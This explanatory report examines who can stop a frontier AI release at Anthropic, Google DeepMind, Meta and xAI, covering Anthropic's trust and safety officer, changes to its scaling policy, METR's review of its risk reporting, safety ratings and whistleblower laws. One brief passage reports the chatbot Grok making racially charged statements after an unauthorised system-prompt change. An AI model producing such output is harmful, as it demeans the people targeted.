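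In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's offer for Twitter to illustrate the problem. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. At Anthropic, they could also refuse such an offer without expecting shareholders to replace most of them.

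This is a good answer to concerns about ordinary stock market pressure, but it does less to show that the trust can restrain the founders, whom public shareholders don't threaten anyway. The duty is also vague. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when that benefit "becomes costly".

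The override also has a reasonable defence. Without one, a handful of trustees who choose their own successors could damage the company, and nobody could stop them. But Anthropic could have guarded against that by giving the power to a court or another outside body, rather than to insiders whom the trust is supposed to check.

### The trust's record

The trust has been slow to use its powers. Anthropic announced it in September 2023, and the trustees elected their first director in May 2024. When that director left two years later, the seat stayed empty for at least four months while Anthropic prepared one of the largest share offerings in history. This was a significant lapse because an empty seat could cost the trust its board majority.

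Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership supports this. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trust's first members included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC.

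The directors the trust had elected by October were similar: Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and, apparently, Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. People with such careers should be good at noticing when an executive is evasive, and their reputations don't depend on Anthropic's approval. They are less able to notice that a safety test was badly designed, so they rely on the company's own specialists to explain the results.

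Trustees hold no Anthropic stock, but one left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. The prospect of a senior job is also a financial interest, and a ban on trustees taking such jobs for a few years after they leave the trust would remove it.

The best evidence that the trust matters is its reported role in Anthropic's 2026 decision to limit the release of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The trustees cannot give management orders, although Bilanz describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, so any influence they had on Mythos must have come through advice or through the directors. Anthropic's leaders also had their own reasons for caution, so the episode suggests that they listen to the trustees, but not that the trustees could have limited the release against the leaders' wishes.

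### The officer inside the company

The RSO deals with models much earlier than the trustees do. Under the 2025 version of the RSP, staff tested each new model and reported on its capabilities and, where necessary, its safeguards. The chief executive and the RSO then decided together whether the model had reached a danger threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. Since the policy called for both to approve, an RSO who refused should have been able to block a release.

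An RSO who did so would have been in an awkward position, because the officer is an executive who works under the chief executive, and the policy gave the post no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over as RSO from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Both are co-founders and belong to the company that holds the founders' Class F share.

A chief executive may find a founder harder to sack or ignore than any other employee, which is an argument for giving a founder the job. But each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Giving away 80%, as each has pledged to do, would still leave about $4 billion. A founder who is also chief science officer may be judging models from his own research programme. Under the three lines model, different people would hold the two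 jobs.

Staff could report suspected breaches of the policy to the RSO anonymously. The 2025 version promised protection from retaliation and a way to take a complaint about the RSO to a member of the board. The RSO had to tell the board about breaches that posed a material risk. The chief executive and the RSO proposed changes to the policy and the board approved them, while the trust only had to be consulted.

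### How the commitments changed

The RSO can enforce only what the policy requires, and Anthropic has made the policy less strict over time. The first version, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A revision in May 2025 narrowed the security standard for more dangerous models, so it no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal them. Anthropic applied that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4, about a week later.

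The biggest change came with the third version, in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It said it would consider delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, and it promised regular public reports on its models' risks. Kaplan defended the change, arguing that a pause by one company would not help anyone while its rivals carried on.

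That could well be right about the effect of a lone pause, but the third version of the policy changed the RSO's job. Under the first version, an employee or a trustee could point to a rule and ask whether Anthropic had kept it. Now the decision to delay depends much more on how the company's leaders judge the race and the risks, and outsiders rely on the risk reports to follow their reasoning. A misleading report therefore does more damage than it would have done in 2023.

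### The AI research threshold

The RSP has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a speed-up. In November 2026, METR published a review that found Anthropic's August risk report had understated the speed-up.

METR, which had seen internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Five days later, in an amended share-offering document, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

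The two positions are closer than they look. METR measured progress on tasks with clear goals, and faster progress on those does not prove that research as a whole sped up equally. Anthropic also deserves credit for declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast instead of waiting for firmer evidence, and for giving METR the access that made the criticism possible.

The episode is still discouraging as a test of the internal procedure. The RSO, the board and the trust could all have questioned the August report before outsiders did, yet the understatement reached the public. Anthropic may have been reassessing its position before METR published, so the timing does not prove that the review caused the declaration. But Anthropic made the declaration in a document where misleading investors can bring legal liability, which gave it a reason for care that an ordinary safety report does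 not. Readers cannot settle the disagreement themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

### The five tests

The RSO knows what is happening inside the company but is too close to management. The trustees are more independent, although they get much of their information from the company. If the RSO reported to the trustees and could be dismissed only with their consent, the RSO would be much more independent and the trustees much better informed.

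| Test | LTBT | RSO |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Trustees choose their successors, in consultation with Anthropic | An executive post, whose first two holders were co-founders |
| Information | Advance notice of some actions, but otherwise dependent on the company | Direct access to staff, test results and reports of breaches |
| Power to stop a decision | Only through directors, and one of its four seats needs extra approval | Shared approval of releases with the chief executive under the 2025 policy |
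| Override or dissolution | Founders and employees can together overrule it | No protection from dismissal in the 2025 policy, and the board can change the rules |
| Visibility to outsiders | Membership is public, but its governing agreement was still unpublished in October 2026 | Public risk reports, but outsiders cannot see much of the evidence |

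## How do other companies compare, and what can outsiders check?

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave a body outside management a legal right to choose directors. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have nothing comparable. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way, and Elon Musk controls xAI. Safety staff at these three companies can advise against a release, and Google requires a committee's approval, but neither the staff nor the committee has an evident way to overrule a determined founder.

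### DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never announced who sat on it. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google refused, and co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff that spring that the talks had ended. Instead, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

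Google's objection was understandable, since it was paying for the research and would have lost control over it. DeepMind's founders had also given up most of their bargaining power when they sold the company. Anthropic's founders could design the Long-Term Benefit Trust themselves because they had not sold theirs.

DeepMind's health division had a panel of independent reviewers who published annual reports on its work, but the panel closed after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the division. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and the combined unit now builds the Gemini models used throughout Google's products. Demis Hassabis stepped down as the unit's chief executive in August 2026 to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

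### Who approves a Gemini release

Google DeepMind has had two main safety councils. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King have chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and products against Google's AI principles. Legg has led the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. All three were company executives, so these are management bodies, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

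Google DeepMind's main safety commitment is its *Frontier Safety Framework*. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that version 3.1 came out in April 2026 and was still the latest in September. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Once a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

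The framework does not identify that function. An earlier version listed the two councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that could approve plans for dealing with a dangerous model. The newer version is less detailed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by outside experts. The index concludes that it is unclear which body, if any, could halt a release independently of Google's executives.

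Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases", so the forum can presumably refuse one. But the report does not identify the forum's members or explain what happens if a senior executive disagrees with them. It also describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, which advises on the long-term risks and benefits of AGI. The council is the closest thing Google has to board-level oversight of these issues, but it doesn't decide on releases, and some of its members are the managers whom an independent body would have to oversee.

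In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public over safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Like Anthropic's decision on Mythos, this shows that the company's leaders were cautious, but not that a safety council could have required them to withhold the model.

The month before, Google decided to move DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, into the division that handles lobbying and public policy, which may have made such resistance harder. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal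 report.

Separating testers from the people whose model they test has some merit. But a lobbying division protects the company's interests with governments, so it has its own reasons to dislike an alarming test result. A team that reported to Alphabet's board would have the benefit of separation without that conflict.

Google DeepMind told The Guardian in 2025 that outside ratings had not taken all of its safety work into account. The index's entry on who makes decisions at Google supports that complaint, because it omits the Launch Review forum. Google could deal with much of the criticism by publishing the forum's membership and the rules for overriding it.

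### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Meta is clearer than Google about who decides whether to release a model. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it updated in April 2026, the Chief AI Officer approves each release after consulting the relevant teams. A Director of Alignment and Risk assesses the risks and can ask for more tests or safeguards, but works under the Chief AI Officer. Meta created the Chief AI Officer role in 2025 for Alexandr Wang, who was also to lead the lab that builds its most advanced models. The framework therefore lets the executive responsible for producing a model decide whether it is safe to release.

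Meta lets employees report suspected violations of the framework anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Under the procedures Meta was still developing in mid-2026, these reports would go to an internal governance team, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer, so a complaint about a release would reach the person who had approved it.

Meta's board has general oversight of products and legal compliance, but the framework gives it no stated power over releases. Even if it did, Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive and holds about 60% of the votes, so he could replace directors who opposed him. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but Zuckerberg can defeat these proposals with his own votes. Meta's board argues that the arrangement lets the company focus on the long term. It does help when investors want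 a product rushed out, but it doesn't stop Zuckerberg from rushing one out himself. Meta's Oversight Board can't stop him either, because it has no authority over the release of AI models.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has even less. Its *Risk Management Framework*, from August 2025, assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers and allows the company to shut systems down temporarily. However, the Future of Life Institute found that it does not specify who makes release decisions, and that it provides for no advisory, audit or oversight body. xAI also reserves the right to release a model whose expected benefits outweigh the risks that a test has found. With nobody assigned to do the weighing, the decision is in practice up to Musk and the managers he appoints.

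xAI once had a legal commitment to the public. It became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing the change. It continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation for about a year afterwards. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. The episode is a warning about relying on corporate form alone, since the controlling owner could remove the commitment and outsiders took more than a year to notice.

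In 2025 Grok made racially charged statements after what xAI called an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives. xAI responded by publishing the prompts, making it more open about them than OpenAI, Google or Meta. It has said much less in response to criticism of its governance. When Reuters asked about a poor safety rating in December 2025, xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies".

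### What the ratings measure

For the Summer 2026 edition of the index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies in six areas. The evidence came mainly from public documents and news reports. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered and xAI did not. Each expert graded only some areas and could choose how to weigh each piece of evidence. The institute then averaged the grades.

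SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, scores companies' safety frameworks against established practice in other industries. In its 2025 ratings, no company scored better than "weak". The table compares these ratings with the index's results.

| Company | Index: governance and accountability | Index: safety frameworks | Index: whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
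| Anthropic | B | B- | 5.7 | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 5.4 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | 5.6 | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 4.7 | 22% |
| xAI | F | D | 1.0 | 18% |

Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is the company's legal structure. Who can stop a release counts toward the safety frameworks grade instead, where the gap between Anthropic and Google is smaller. Anthropic's B for governance therefore doesn't mean that experts judged its trust capable of blocking a dangerous model.

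SaferAI's percentages are also dated, because every company in the table except OpenAI has since changed its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a company could score 54%, triple the median, just by adopting the best practices its competitors already used, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard.

The index acknowledges a more basic limitation: it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are true. A grader who read OpenAI's documents in the autumn of 2023 would have seen how powerful its board was, but not how little the directors knew. Ratings based on documents can identify a missing power, as at xAI, with some confidence, but they are much worse at showing whether an existing power works.

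The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. One of the index's 37 indicators, outside the governance area, is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence. The grading panel includes the founder of Encode, a group that has often criticised OpenAI. This is a reason to read the evidence as well as the grades, but it doesn't undermine findings that anyone can check against the companies' own frameworks.

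An audit could check more than a reading of company documents can. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to give oversight of severe risks to a board committee or another independent body, and to appoint someone to check the process on the board's behalf. Google signed the code, but the index found neither arrangement in Google's framework.

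The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a safety standards body that the three companies hope to launch by early 2027, without government oversight. Common standards would make it easier to compare companies. But if the companies choose the body's leaders and fund it, it will raise the same doubts about independence as their internal committees.

### What a whistleblower can do

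Employees sometimes see problems that auditors and other outsiders wouldn't think to ask about. Former OpenAI staff's complaints about restrictive exit agreements helped persuade legislators to protect employees. The most important resulting law so far is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026.

The law's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not extend to contractors, or to an engineer in another department who happens to see something alarming. A protected employee may report one of two things:

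- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a violation of SB 53 itself

The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Someone who suffers retaliation can sue. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with their directors at least once a quarter, except with any director accused in the report.

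SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and makes it unlawful for them to break it, so the right to report violations of the law also covers breaches of the framework. For example, an executive might tell colleagues that a new model could skip a review that the framework required, much as Murati testified that Altman had told her about GPT-4 Turbo. A safety employee who knew the review was required could now report this to the attorney general as a possible violation. Other employees may have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct.

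Whistleblowing gets around two weaknesses of internal oversight bodies. It can reveal information that management has kept from the board, and it can get that information to someone the chief executive can't fire. An oversight body that the founder controls might never act on the same evidence.

Whistleblowing is still a poor substitute for a body that can stop a release. Reports often come after the damage, and the attorney general has to understand a technical dispute before acting on it. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies. Employees who report risk their careers and may have seen only part of the evidence. They also have few violations to report if their company's framework is vague, so xAI's failure to specify who makes decisions weakens this check too.

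SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director who wrote a critical memoir, faces fines of $50,000 for each breach of a ruling that bars her from promoting it or disparaging the company. Meta obtained the ruling in private arbitration by relying on an agreement she signed when she left. Her dispute isn't about AI safety, but employees at an AI lab could reasonably conclude that criticizing their employer publicly might expose them to similar penalties.

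The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide, whatever their role. They could tell regulators, Congress or their managers about breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if that failure broke no law. Companies could not use contracts to make workers give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration, and a worker who won a dispute could get the job back with double the lost pay.

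The bill went to a Senate committee. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Public trust in self-governance

Surveys suggest that most Americans would not leave safety oversight to the companies. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of 5,410 US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among about 1,000 AI experts, 55% said the same, so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't explain the distrust. However, "responsibly" covers more than catastrophic risk, and Pew did the interviews in 2024, before most of the events that have since tested these companies.

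In a Gallup survey of 3,128 US adults in spring 2025, 72% wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests on AI systems.
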